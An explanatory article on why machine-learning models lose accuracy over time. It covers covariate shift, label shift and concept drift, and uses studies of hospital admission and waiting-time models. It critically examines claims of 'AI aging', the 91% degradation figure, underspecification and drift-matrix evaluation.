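# Why machine-learning models become unstable over time, and how to test for it

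## What can change after a model has been trained?

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into a prediction. Training sets its adjustable numbers, called parameters, using past data, and people then apply the model to later cases. A model left unchanged can lose accuracy as conditions move away from those in the training data. Refitting it on newer data can change its parameters, change its answers about the same person, or make it work less evenly across groups of people. Researchers call these problems dataset shift, concept drift and model degradation. They use the terms inconsistently, so this section starts with one model.

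*Characteristics and Admission Preferences of Pediatric Emergency Patients* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes models that predict how long a child waits between registering and first seeing a doctor. They were built from 183,024 usable records of visits in 2021 to the emergency department of a children's hospital in Beijing. The median wait was 27.5 minutes, but nearly a fifth of patients waited more than 100 minutes. The models used 27 inputs, and the number of low-urgency patients already in the queue contributed most.

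Those visits, from 1 January to 31 December 2021, form the model's *snapshot*, the fixed body of data it was trained on. The last day of the snapshot is the *cutoff*. *Model age* is the time between the cutoff and the moment of use, so a forecast made on 30 June 2022 would come from a model six months old. Guo and colleagues measured errors by cross-validation, repeatedly setting aside a tenth of the visits, fitting the model on the rest and testing it on that tenth. Every test visit therefore fell inside 2021, so the published errors describe a model of age zero and don't measure how well it would have done in 2022.

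The simplest model in that study was a linear regression. Cut down to one input, and with invented numbers, it might read:

predicted wait in minutes = 5 + 1.2 × (children in the queue)

The 1.2 is a *feature weight*, the coefficient a model gives an input variable. Each extra child in the queue adds 1.2 minutes to the forecast, which is 29 minutes for a queue of 20. The most accurate model in the study, XGBoost, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and has no single coefficient for each input. For such models, researchers report *feature importance*, a measure of how much each input contributes to the predictions.

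### Frozen, retrained and updated models

Suppose the hospital installs the formula and leaves it alone. It now has a *frozen model*, one whose parameters stay unchanged after training. Only the fit between the formula and the hospital can change, although people often say that the model itself "drifts". If new doctors arrive and each child in the queue now adds 0.7 minutes, the formula still adds 1.2 and its forecasts come out too long.

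*Retraining* means fitting the model afresh on a newer or larger body of data. The weight might then move from 1.2 to 0.7 because the hospital changed, or because of the fitting itself. Much depends on which data go into the new snapshot. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared a frozen model with nine retraining schedules, from weekly to once every three years, at Perth Children's Hospital in Australia. The retraining used a rolling window of data. In a companion study of a general hospital in the same city, *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026), Williams, Sinha and colleagues retrained on everything recorded so far. They warn that a large but recent change can remain under-represented in a snapshot that only grows.

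*Incremental updating* adjusts an existing model's parameters with new data instead of starting afresh. Suppose the formula above forecast a wait of 29 minutes for a child who found 20 others in the queue, and the child waited 15. The forecast was 14 minutes too high. A standard rule lowers the weight by a small fraction (say 0.0001) of 2 × 14 × 20, from 1.20 to about 1.14, and adjusts it again after the next child's wait. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) describes the usual routine as test-then-train, in which the model predicts each new case and learns from it only once the outcome is known. Such a model's cutoff moves forward with every case, while older data continue to influence the weights to a degree that is hard to state.

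The word "frozen" has a second use. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) apply it to large networks pretrained on other data. They hold these networks' parameters fixed but train a new final layer on each period, so only part of the model is frozen, and the final layer's weights change from one cutoff to the next.

### Three ways the data can shift

Write x for the inputs and y for the outcome. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two, and it splits in two ways:

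P(x, y) = P(y∣x) · P(x) = P(x∣y) · P(y)

P(y∣x) is the probability of an outcome given the inputs, and P(x∣y) is the probability of the inputs given the outcome. *Temporal distribution shift* is any change in P(x, y) over time. Its three named forms differ in which factor of P(x, y) changes.

| Form | What changes | What stays the same | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | frequency of the inputs, P(x) | P(y∣x) | virtual drift, population drift |
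| Label shift | frequency of the outcomes, P(y) | P(x∣y) | prior probability shift, target shift |
| Concept drift | relation from input to outcome, P(y∣x) | in the strictest definitions, P(x) | real concept drift, concept shift |

In this example of covariate shift, a frozen model predicts whether a child will wait more than an hour, based only on whether the queue is long or short. In the snapshot of 1,000 visits, 80% of the 500 children who met a long queue waited over an hour, as did 20% of the 500 who met a short one. The model gives exactly those probabilities. In a bad winter, 800 of 1,000 children meet a long queue, but the rate for each queue length stays the same. The number of children who wait over an hour rises from 500 to 680, and the model's probabilities also add up to 680.

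Covariate shift alone does not harm a model that has learned the right relation for all inputs. It causes problems when the learned relation is only approximately right, or when new inputs fall outside the range of the training data. The linear regression in Beijing had the first problem. It did poorly in the less crowded months, when the tree-based models followed the actual waits much more closely. A run of quiet months would raise its average error even if the relation between queues and waits stayed the same.

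Concept drift would occur if the queues stayed as they were in the snapshot but the hospital added doctors, so that a long queue led to a long wait 40% of the time instead of 80%. Only 300 children in 1,000 would then wait over an hour, but the frozen model would still predict 500. If staff treated any probability above one half as a yes, the model would be right for 600 children, down from 800. Something like this happened at the real hospital, which put more emergency physicians on duty at the end of June 2021. Waits fell even though arrivals rose.

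Whether that event counts as concept drift depends on the model's inputs. If the queue is the only input, the relation between queue and wait has changed, which is concept drift. If the number of doctors is also an input, the relation between the inputs and the wait may be the same as before. The event is then covariate shift, because a new combination of queue and staffing has become common. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, use the term "hidden context" for an influence that none of the available inputs measures. Much of what looks like concept drift may be covariate shift in a variable that nobody recorded.

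Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, reserve the term label shift for problems where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Suppose a model flags influenza whenever a child has a fever. Of 1,000 children, 100 have influenza, and 80 of those have a fever, as do 90 of the other 900. A flagged child then has influenza with probability 80/170, or 47%. During an outbreak, 500 of 1,000 children have influenza. Fever is as common as before in each group, so 400 children with influenza and 50 without it have a fever, and the probability rises to 400/450, or 89%.

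The flagging rule has not changed, and it still catches 80% of influenza cases and clears 90% of the other children. Yet the share of correct answers falls from 89% to 85%. Prati and de Faria warn that accuracy and several related scores depend on how common the outcome is, so these scores can set off a drift alarm even when the classifier is as good as before. They propose monitoring the two rates that stayed constant here, at 80% and 90%.

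The influenza example also shows why the three forms are hard to tell apart. Label shift raised P(y∣x) from 47% to 89% and also changed the frequency of fever. Bayram and colleagues argue more generally that a change in any one factor forces a change in at least one other, because the two factorisations must agree. The definitions separate the forms by what stays constant, which an analyst usually has to assume.

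Mixtures may well be the normal case. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that simultaneous changes in both factors were rarer than the pure forms and impossible to solve. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, and Holzinger and Colletti hold instead that the forms commonly occur together. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, analyses a type of shift that arises when label shift and covariate shift follow one another. The Perth children's data support the later view. From early 2022, when COVID-19 cases surged there, both the mix of patients and the relation between triage information and admission changed.

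"Concept drift" itself has at least four meanings in this literature:

- *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) limits it to a change in P(y∣x) while P(x) stays the same.
- Lu and colleagues use it for any change in P(x, y), on the grounds that the forms tend to come together and that more and more authors do so.
- *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) requires the change to be unforeseeable.
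- In both Perth studies it means the decline in the model's performance.

The last usage causes the most confusion because it names a symptom after one of its possible causes. The narrow sense, a change in how the outcome depends on the input, is the most useful for finding out what went wrong.

### Changes in the world and changes in the record

Data can also shift while patients and diseases stay the same. A new thermometer that reads 0.3 degrees higher will make some healthy children appear feverish in a model's inputs. The best-documented case in medicine occurred in October 2015, when American hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, which increased the number of codes from about 13,000 to 68,000.

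Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, looked for breaks in the records of more than 40,000 patients at one American medical centre between 2008 and 2019. They first merged the codes from both editions into shared chapters, partly to reduce the effect of the change. The years still fell into two clusters, before and after the switch, and the performance of models that predicted deaths in hospital divided the years in a similar way. The match is approximate because the dates in that database are accurate only to within a year. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* gives monthly results, which show the timing more precisely. A model for heart failure and stroke, trained on patients up to the end of 2013, slowly became worse at ranking patients by risk, then declined quickly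 between October and December 2015.

The repair depends on what changed. If only the coding changed, someone can in principle translate the new codes back into the old inputs and keep the model. If the disease or the care changed, translation won't help, and the model has to be retrained on new outcomes. Both kinds of change can happen at once. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* gives the example of the pandemic, which brought new diagnosis codes and changed how existing codes related to one another.

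Shifts also differ in timing. The coding switch was *sudden*. A *gradual* change can go unnoticed from month to month. At the general hospital in Perth, for example, the mean age of emergency patients rose by 1.7 years between the first and last years of a six-year test. *Seasonal* change recurs, and *Learning from Data Streams* does not count it as drift because a model should learn predictable patterns such as hot summers and cool winters.

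A model can learn the effect of a season only if its snapshot includes that season. In Beijing, waits were long from April to July 2021 and short in February and late August. One year of records includes each month only once, so nobody can tell whether this pattern repeats every year, and the researchers call for more data to confirm the seasonality. *Predicting Waiting Times for Medical Tasks in a Pediatric Hospital* (Guo, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a later study from a Beijing children's hospital, covers waits for tests and scans and uses the month as one of six inputs. Its snapshot runs from 1 November 2024 to 13 March 2025, so a model trained on it would have to predict waits in its first summer without any summer data.

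### Measures of performance and two meanings of bias

The usual score for predictions of a numerical outcome, such as minutes of waiting, is the *mean squared error*, the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual values. Squaring makes large errors count heavily. Errors of 10 and 50 minutes give a mean squared error of 1,300, whose square root is 36 minutes, while their average (the *mean absolute error*) is 30 minutes. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* used the mean absolute error for this reason, because its hospital stays ranged from four hours to 714 days.

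For yes-or-no outcomes, *accuracy* is the share of correct answers. When the outcome is rare, a useless model can have high accuracy. Before the outbreak, a rule that never flagged anybody for influenza would have been right 90% of the time, one percentage point better than the fever rule.

*AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (also written AUROC), is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the outcome than to a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. *Calibration* is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% chance of admission are admitted.

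A model's calibration can worsen even if its AUC doesn't. Halving every predicted probability, for example, leaves the AUC unchanged but ruins the calibration. In the general-hospital study, the frozen model's AUC averaged 0.875 over six years of later data, slightly above the 0.860 of its training period. But its forecast of the beds needed each day, which is the sum of the patients' admission probabilities, went from almost exact to wrong by 7.4 beds on average. Monitoring only the AUC would not have revealed this error.

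"Bias" has two senses. One is *systematic error*, a tendency to err in the same direction. For example, the frozen model at Perth Children's Hospital came to predict too few admissions after 2022. The other is *unequal performance between groups*. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) cites a detector of acute kidney injury that worked less well for women because its training data contained too few of them. Either kind of bias can occur without the other. A model that forecasts every wait ten minutes too short has a systematic error but treats all groups alike. A model whose forecasts are exact for boys but, for girls, are ten minutes too long as often as they are ten minutes too short has no systematic error but performs worse for girls.

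## How quickly do models lose accuracy when nobody updates them?

Models that nobody updates lose accuracy at different rates, and some lose little. In *AI Gone Astray* (2022), Yang, Karstens and colleagues imitated two commercial products by training models to predict sepsis from hospital records. Over a decade, the AUC of one neural network fell from 0.729 to 0.525, which is close to chance, but only some of the models declined. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* reports that a score fixed in 2015 ranked American adolescents about as well in 2023.

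The best-known figure comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which reports that models lost quality as they aged in 91% of the cases tested. The researchers named this effect "AI aging".

### A simulation of 20,000 deployments

Vela and colleagues wanted to measure how error grows with a model's age, whatever the calendar date. They collected 32 datasets from four industries.

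| Industry | Datasets | Outcome to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Air travel | 15 | departure delays at US airports |
| Finance | 11 | next-day closing prices of large US companies' shares |
| Hospital operations | 4 | delays before outpatient examinations |
| Weather | 2 | next-day temperature and humidity in Basel |

The researchers applied four standard methods to each dataset: ridge regression (a linear regression that penalises large weights), a random forest (an average of many decision trees), XGBoost and a neural network. This gave 128 pairs of model and dataset. Every pair had to start well, with an R² (the share of the outcome's variance that the model accounts for) between 0.7 and 0.9. The researchers excluded datasets whose outcome jumped suddenly, because they were most interested in failures that a user would have no reason to expect from the data.

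Each simulated deployment began with a random date, t₀. The program trained a model on the year of data ending at t₀, picked a random age dT, and tested the model on data starting dT days later. It then divided the mean squared error (MSE) at that age by the error at training time:

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

The team ran 20,000 such simulations and plotted each relative error against the model's age. The maximum age was half the period a dataset covered, or about five years for the Basel weather data. Curves on the plot showed the median and the 25th and 75th percentiles at each age. For example, a median of 1.3 at 200 days would mean that half the models of that age had an error at least 30% above their starting error.

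The charts showed several patterns:

- **Gradual change.** Relative error rose no faster than a straight line and sometimes fell back. This group includes a hospital model and a weather model whose errors barely moved for several years.
- **Sudden failure.** One neural network stayed accurate for about a year and then deteriorated quickly, while a ridge regression on the same data remained accurate.
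- **Growing spread.** The median error stayed fairly low, but the gap between the best and worst quarters of the simulations widened. A user who watched only the average would miss this.
- **Seasonal cycles.** Error rose and fell over 365 days in some airport and hospital data, although plots of the raw data showed no obvious season. A weather model trained on three months of data had a stronger cycle and higher peaks than one trained on a full year.

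They also saw errors bunch around a few values, which they compared to the attractors of chaos theory.

For decisions about retraining, Vela and colleagues proposed a simpler measure, the probability that a model of a given age still has a relative error below 2. A relative error of 2 means that the mean squared error has doubled, which raises the typical error by a factor of √2, so an error of 10 minutes becomes about 14. They plotted this probability for the four methods on two of the datasets and found that it differed widely between methods and datasets, and was not always high even for young models.

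The threshold of 2 is stricter for good models than for mediocre ones. If the outcome varies as much as before, doubling a model's error lowers an R² of 0.9 to 0.8 and an R² of 0.7 to 0.4. The first model fails the test even though its R² is still higher than the second model's was at the start.

### What the 91% counts

Vela and colleagues report that 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs degraded, but they don't say over what period, so the figure doesn't show how quickly models decline. They also give no numerical criterion for degradation, so a model whose error rose by 5% over three years might count the same as one that collapsed.

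The 128 pairs are also far from independent. Each dataset is counted four times, once for each method, and 26 of the 32 datasets come from airports and shares, so those two industries supply 104 of the pairs. Datasets within each industry are also related, because a storm or an airline's new timetable delays flights at many airports at once, and large companies' shares rise and fall together with the market. If every airport and share model had degraded, the overall rate would have been at least 81%, whatever happened to the other models. The evidence is closer to four case studies than to 128 separate trials, which is too little to support a percentage for models in general.

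The team's choice of data may have biased the result in either direction. Leaving out abrupt changes removed some of the most likely causes of failure. Requiring a good starting score probably had the opposite effect, because some good scores are slightly inflated by luck and tend to fall later.

Other writers soon dropped these limits. Towards Data Science's *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time* and Fiddler AI's *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time* both apply the result to all machine-learning models. Academic papers overstate it too. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites Vela and colleagues to support the claim that most clinical AI models become much less effective within years, although only four of the 32 datasets came from a hospital and all four concerned delays. *High Time for Pathology AI* is more careful and treats the figure as a result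 about 128 combinations, not an estimate of how many pathology tools will degrade.

### Can models age without drift?

Vela and colleagues also argue that drift in the data may trigger ageing but cannot fully explain it, and that the true causes lie in the models. Their reasons are that random start dates minimise the influence of drift, that the outcomes they chose changed smoothly, and that two methods could age differently on the same data.

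Choosing start dates at random does not remove the effect of drift. The invented formula from the previous section forecasts a wait of 5 minutes plus 1.2 minutes for each child in the queue. If the true time per child falls by 0.1 minutes every year, a model trained on any date will overestimate it by 0.3 minutes three years later. For a queue of 20 children, its forecast will be 6 minutes too long, which adds 36 to the squared error. This increase is the same whether the model was trained in 2010 or 2015, so averaging over start dates does not reduce it.

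Averaging does remove the peculiarities of single periods. Holzinger and Colletti average for this reason in their forgetting curves, which show the mean AUC for each length of time between the cutoff and the test period. On texts from a preprint server, eight of their networks decayed by only 2.5 to 2.9%.

The relation between inputs and outcome can also change without a visible change in the outcome. Suppose the average queue grows from 20 children to 30, while extra staff cut the wait added by each child from 1.2 minutes to 0.8. The average wait stays at 29 minutes, so a plot of waits shows nothing unusual, but the frozen formula now forecasts 41 minutes. Vela and colleagues screened their datasets for abrupt changes in the outcome, which would not detect this change. Something similar may have happened in their own hospital data, where the weights of a model predicting waits changed with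 the training date.

Drift can cause two methods to lose accuracy at different rates on the same data, because drift in one input harms a model that relies on that input but not a model that ignores it. The choice of method therefore matters, but a difference between methods is weaker evidence against drift than it seems.

Showing that models age without drift requires knowing what error curve to expect when nothing drifts. A process is *stationary* if its statistical behaviour does not change over time. If the process were stationary and each case were independent of earlier cases, a model's expected error would be the same at every age and the relative error would stay near 1.

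Most real series are correlated over short periods, and this changes the prediction. Suppose waits depend on the queue, on chance, and on an unrecorded influence, such as staff sickness, that wanders around a fixed average. A model trained today absorbs today's level of that influence into its constant. Let s² be the variance of the influence, v the variance due to chance, and rᵏ the correlation between the influence now and k months later. The expected squared difference between the two levels is s² + s² − 2s²rᵏ, so the model's error at an age of k months is

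MSE(k) = v + 2s²(1 − rᵏ)

With v = 100, s² = 50 and r = 0.9, the relative error is 1.47 after six months, 1.72 after a year and 1.92 after two years, approaching 2 but never exceeding it. A model trained on a whole year would absorb that year's average level, which would change the numbers but not the general shape. The hospital doesn't change in the long run, but its models appear to age for about two years and then stop. Anyone who compared only two of those months would see concept drift caused by a hidden context.

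Permanent drift produces a different curve. In the falling-weight example, the squared error grows by 36 after three years and by 144 after six, and it does not level off. Vela and colleagues did not compare their curves with a stationary baseline, so fading correlation, permanent drift or both could explain their rising errors. Their experiment therefore gives little reason to treat ageing as a separate phenomenon.

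Another weakness of relative error is that it compares a model with its own past, so it can rise simply because prices have risen. A 2% error is $1 on a $50 share and $2 when the same share reaches $100. The squared error has quadrupled, although the percentage error is unchanged. With prices in dollars, a model retrained that morning would show the same rise.

### Old models compared with fresh ones

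A better test is to apply an old model and a recently trained one to the same new data. If the new period is harder to predict, both will do worse, so only the gap between them measures how much accuracy the old model has lost by not being updated.

Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, ran this comparison on the records of more than 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They chose 242 outcomes, including new diagnoses, abnormal laboratory results and medical procedures, and predicted whether each would occur within three months. For each year from 2015 to 2020, they trained one logistic regression on that year's data and another on the previous year's, then tested both on the later year. They counted the older model as outdated if its AUC was lower by more than 0.01 and the difference was statistically significant.

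Only 98 of 1,010 such comparisons, or 9.7%, met that standard. Sixty-two of the 98 fell in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted ordinary care. Of the 36 earlier cases, 32 involved laboratory results, and some of those arose from a change in how results were recorded. For example, when laboratories adopted a new formula for estimating kidney function, the same low result began to appear under a different code. Once the codes were merged into one outcome, the 2017 and 2018 models both had an AUC of about 0.91.

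The researchers also searched for groups of patients for whom the older model did worse, and found at least one in 93.0% of the comparisons. This result is less firm than the 9.7%, because the search could use the outcome itself to define a group. It might therefore find one even if two models differed only because of random sampling, and a hospital could not tell in advance which patients belonged to such a group.

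Ji and colleagues then repeated the analysis, this time comparing each model's score with its own score from the year before. This flagged 72 cases, but in 35 of them a newly trained model did no better than the old one by the study's standard. It also missed 61 of the 98 cases in which the old model was outdated. One of the missed cases was the prediction of colonoscopies in 2020. The 2019 model scored higher in 2020 than in 2019, but a model trained on 2020 data scored much higher still.

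A year is a short life for a model. Xiong and colleagues followed models for up to eight years, using the records of patients with mental-health diagnoses at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. The models predicted suicide attempts in the year after a randomly chosen visit. The team trained models for each year from 2010 to 2020 and defined ageing as

(AUC of fresh model − AUC of old model) / (AUC of fresh model − 0.5)

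averaged over the available test years. Subtracting 0.5 makes the result a share of the fresh model's advantage over chance. If a fresh model scores 0.80 and an old one 0.77, the loss is 0.03/0.30, or 10%.

Models trained on all the data up to their cutoff lost 5.1% in accuracy after two years and 12.1% after eight. Models trained on only the latest year lost more than 17% after eight years. A method the team designed to withstand drift lost 2.6% after two years and 7.7% after eight. Another method lost only 5.2% after eight years, but it had less accuracy to lose, since its average AUC when new was 0.730, against 0.815 for the team's method.

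The eight-year figures rest on only three pairs of years, because the training years run from 2010 to 2020. All three pairs span the October 2015 change in diagnosis codes, so the effect of eight years cannot be separated from the effect of that change.

The same formula puts results from other hospitals on a common scale. The losses in this table are calculated from the published AUCs.

| Study and outcome | Age of old model | AUC, old model | AUC, fresh model | Advantage over chance lost |
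|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, admission to a general hospital in Perth | 0–6 years, averaged | 0.875 | 0.893 | 5% |
| *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, death in intensive care in Hong Kong | 9–10 years | 0.852 | 0.878 | 7% |
| Williams and colleagues, admission to Perth Children's Hospital | about 5 years | 0.799 | 0.838 | 12% |
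| Xiong and colleagues, suicide attempts in Boston, 2020 | 4–5 years | 0.824 | 0.888 | 16% |

The fresh models in Hong Kong and Boston were up to a year old, so the losses measured there may be slightly too low. The Hong Kong model lost less accuracy in nine or ten years than the Boston model did in four or five. The Hong Kong results did not improve steadily with newer training data. The model that did best on 2018 data was trained on 2013 data and had an AUC of 0.881.

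At Perth Children's Hospital, the AUC of the frozen model, which was never updated, fell by 0.053 between 2019 and 2024. A model retrained every week also lost 0.013, so about a quarter of the decline was not due to the frozen model's age. At the general hospital, the frozen model's AUC had risen since training, so only a comparison with retrained models could show a loss from not updating it.

### Slow decline and sudden breaks

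These losses of AUC are modest, but forecasts of total demand worsened more. At Perth Children's Hospital, the frozen model's forecast of daily bed demand was off by an average of 2.7 beds in 2019 and 10.6 in 2024. With weekly retraining, the error fell from 2.5 to 1.8.

Errors in predicted risk do not necessarily grow as a model ages. In later surveys, the AUC of the adolescent suicide-attempt score stayed between 0.852 and 0.860. For every 100 adolescents predicted to report an attempt, about 83 did so after two years (2017), 92 after four (2019), 102 after six (2021) and 90 after eight (2023).

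The largest study of a single frozen model followed an algorithm that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate the risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) applied the algorithm's original weights to 27.8 million yearly records of 7.2 million veterans. It found no significant change between 2016 and 2018. But among veterans the algorithm ranked in the top tenth for risk, the share who were hospitalized or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% in 2016 to 14.3% in 2020.

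Most of that fall came from the outcome becoming rarer, as the share of all veterans who entered hospital or died dropped from 3.8% to 3.0%. If the algorithm had kept catching the same share of true cases and flagging the same share of other veterans, that drop alone would have lowered the 18.3% to about 14.9%. Prati and de Faria warn of this effect of label shift. The AUC stayed stable, but predicted probabilities became inaccurate for the veterans at highest risk. When Kolla and colleagues refitted the algorithm without the inputs that had shifted most, the decline was no smaller.

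In several of these studies, accuracy dropped suddenly around particular events. The veterans' algorithm was steady until the pandemic, most cases of outdated insurance models appeared in 2020, and the frozen models at both Perth hospitals did much worse once COVID-19 spread there in early 2022. A model's age partly reflects how many such events have happened since it was trained, which makes short trials hard to interpret. *Implementation and prospective performance evaluation of an intraoperative duration prediction model* reports that forecasts of how long operations would last showed no measurable decline over ten months of live use. That period usefully included the yearly turnover of hospital staff, but it is too short to show how quickly accuracy would decline in later years.

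## Why do models trained on the same data age differently?

Two models can be trained on the same data, perform equally well at first, and then lose accuracy at different rates. For example, Vela and colleagues saw a neural network fail after about a year while a ridge regression trained on the same data stayed accurate. This can happen because the training data doesn't fully determine how a model should make predictions, and different methods fill in the rest differently.

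### Inputs outside the training range

Suppose an outcome y equals 2x, and the training data cover values of x from 0 to 10. A linear regression learns the rule y = 2x. A decision tree divides the range of x into intervals and predicts the average outcome in each, so its predictions rise in steps, the highest just below 20. The two models make almost the same predictions for x between 0 and 10.

At x = 15 the line predicts 30, while the tree still predicts about 20. The line is right if the trend continues, and the tree is right if the outcome levels off at 20. Nothing in the training data favours either model. Random forests and XGBoost combine many trees, so their predictions also stop rising beyond the largest inputs in the snapshot.

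Researchers have tried to extrapolate the models themselves. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, took the change between the last two versions of a neural network and carried it forward:

future parameters ≈ latest parameters + α × (latest − previous) / (time between them)

Here α sets the size of the step. Madaan and colleagues tested this method, and several ways of averaging past versions of the model, on news, academic papers, satellite images and yearbook portraits. No method consistently beat the latest model left unchanged. The best α was sometimes negative, which means a step backwards would have worked better than a step forwards. They argue that without strong assumptions about how the data change, the future can differ from the past in any way.

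### Equal scores from different features

Different models can also fit the data equally well within the range the data cover. Suppose that in a hospital's training data, long queues always coincide with many ambulance arrivals. One model forecasts waits from the queue and another from ambulance arrivals, and both score equally well. If the city later sends its ambulances elsewhere, only the second model fails.

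*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data. These models may behave very differently once conditions change.

The simplest example in D'Amour and colleagues' paper is an epidemic forecast. Each infectious person passes the disease to β others per day at the start and stays infectious for D days on average. While almost everybody is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so only that difference can be estimated from early case counts. The rate is 0.2 per day both with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and with β = 0.7 and D = 2, so the two versions fit the early weeks equally well. But at the peak, the first has 30% of the population infected and the second has 4.5%. The paper shows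 a pair whose peaks differ by orders of magnitude.

They found a similar problem in 15 neural networks that predict acute kidney injury, trained on the records of 703,782 US Department of Veterans Affairs patients. The networks differed only in one component, which came in three types, and in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. On ordinary test data their scores were close, between 34.6 and 36.6 on a scale based on precision and recall.

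The researchers then altered the test records by moving events to other times of day and removing blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The networks' scores fell and varied more, because the networks relied to different degrees on when and how staff ordered tests. Even when two networks differed only in their seed, the alterations changed their decisions mostly for different patients and times. Hospital routines do change, so these networks could well age differently, although an artificial change to the records doesn't prove that they would. A network trained without the time stamps did just as well on ordinary data, so this reliance was also unnecessary.

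### The drift matrix

Holzinger and Colletti tested whether some types of neural network age better than others. They cut each dataset's timeline into periods, trained a model on all the data up to the end of each period, and tested every model on every period. The results form a *drift matrix*, in which the cell M_ij is the performance of the model trained through period i and tested on period j. Such a matrix can also serve as a test before release. Here is an invented one, with accuracy in per cent:

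| Trained through | Tested on period 1 | Tested on period 2 | Tested on period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 90 | 80 | 73 |
| Period 2 | 89 | 91 | 84 |
| Period 3 | 88 | 90 | 92 |

Three scores summarise the matrix:

- The *in-distribution score* is the average of the diagonal, where each model meets held-out data from the last period in its training set. Here it is 91.
- The *future score* is the average of the cells to the right of the diagonal (80, 73 and 84), which is 79.
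- The *decay* is the difference between them, 12 points. For error measures, where lower is better, Holzinger and Colletti reverse the subtraction, so that a positive decay always means a loss.

Their first dataset holds 37,921 portraits from American high-school yearbooks between 1905 and 2013, and the task is to predict each student's recorded sex. They trained four types of network at three sizes each. A multilayer perceptron treats the pixels as a list of numbers. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so it can detect a local pattern wherever it occurs. Residual networks add shortcuts between layers to this design, and vision transformers compare patches of the image with one another. They also used nine networks pretrained on other images, replacing only the final layer.

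Seven of the 21 results are in the table. The last column, calculated from the published scores, is the decay divided by the difference between the model's in-distribution score and the score expected from guessing, about 50%.

| Network | Parameters | In-distribution (%) | Future (%) | Decay (points) | Advantage over chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small perceptron | 98,000 | 69.4 | 62.3 | 7.1 | 37% |
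| Large perceptron | 2.1 million | 84.9 | 72.7 | 12.2 | 35% |
| Small convolutional | 94,000 | 87.0 | 74.7 | 12.3 | 33% |
| Large convolutional | 2.1 million | 92.7 | 79.0 | 13.7 | 32% |
| Large vision transformer | 2.2 million | 68.3 | 60.3 | 8.0 | 44% |
| DINOv3-S (pretrained) | 21.6 million | 65.8 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 50% |
| ConvNeXt-S (pretrained) | 49.5 million | 79.8 | 70.6 | 9.2 | 31% |

Holzinger and Colletti attribute the larger decay of convolutional networks to their *inductive bias*, the assumptions built into a model's design. Local filters pick out the details that best separate the classes in a given period, and those details soon lose their meaning as hairstyles, clothing and image quality change. Maps of the most influential pixels fit this explanation. These pixels cluster around the eyes in a convolutional network trained on data through 1970, but are scattered across the whole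 picture, including the background, in a perceptron.

### Smaller decay is not better performance

Holzinger and Colletti conclude from these results that the model with the best score when new is often the least robust in use, which is true only if robustness means a small drop in accuracy. The large convolutional network lost almost 14 points and the small perceptron 7, but the convolutional network was still right about 79% of the time on future years, against 62% for the perceptron. The ten networks with the highest in-distribution scores rank in exactly the same order on future years, so the ordinary held-out score would have been enough to choose among them for future accuracy.

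A weak model also has less performance to lose because it starts closer to chance. The small perceptron lost a slightly larger share of its advantage over chance than the large convolutional network did.

Size also accounts for part of the contrast. At 2.1 million parameters, the perceptron decayed by 12.2 points and the convolutional network by 13.7, a gap of 1.5 points. At just under 100,000 parameters, the gap was 5.2 points. Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that they did not match the model types for size, and they ran no formal significance tests.

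The averages also hide large differences between cutoffs. For models trained through 1944, the pretrained networks lost 21.4 points on average and the convolutional ones 16.7, the reverse of the overall pattern. For models trained through 1978, decay was mostly negative because portraits from that year were harder to classify than later ones. Cutoffs before 1930 supply more than a third of the cells in the future score because they have the most future years to test on, even though few portraits survive from that time. Networks trained only on portraits from 1905 did no better than guessing.

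The second dataset is a sample of 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, with the star rating as the outcome. The score is a mean squared error that gives each rating level equal weight. Recurrent networks, which process a review word by word, had some of the lowest errors when new but also the largest decay, up to 0.128. Simple networks that ignore word order decayed by 0.075 to 0.089. Among models trained only on the first half of 2014, the simple networks overtook the recurrent ones, with an average future error of 0.99 compared with 1.10. With a training cutoff in 2017 or later, the recurrent networks were ahead again. A small transformer with middling decay had the lowest future error overall, 0.776.

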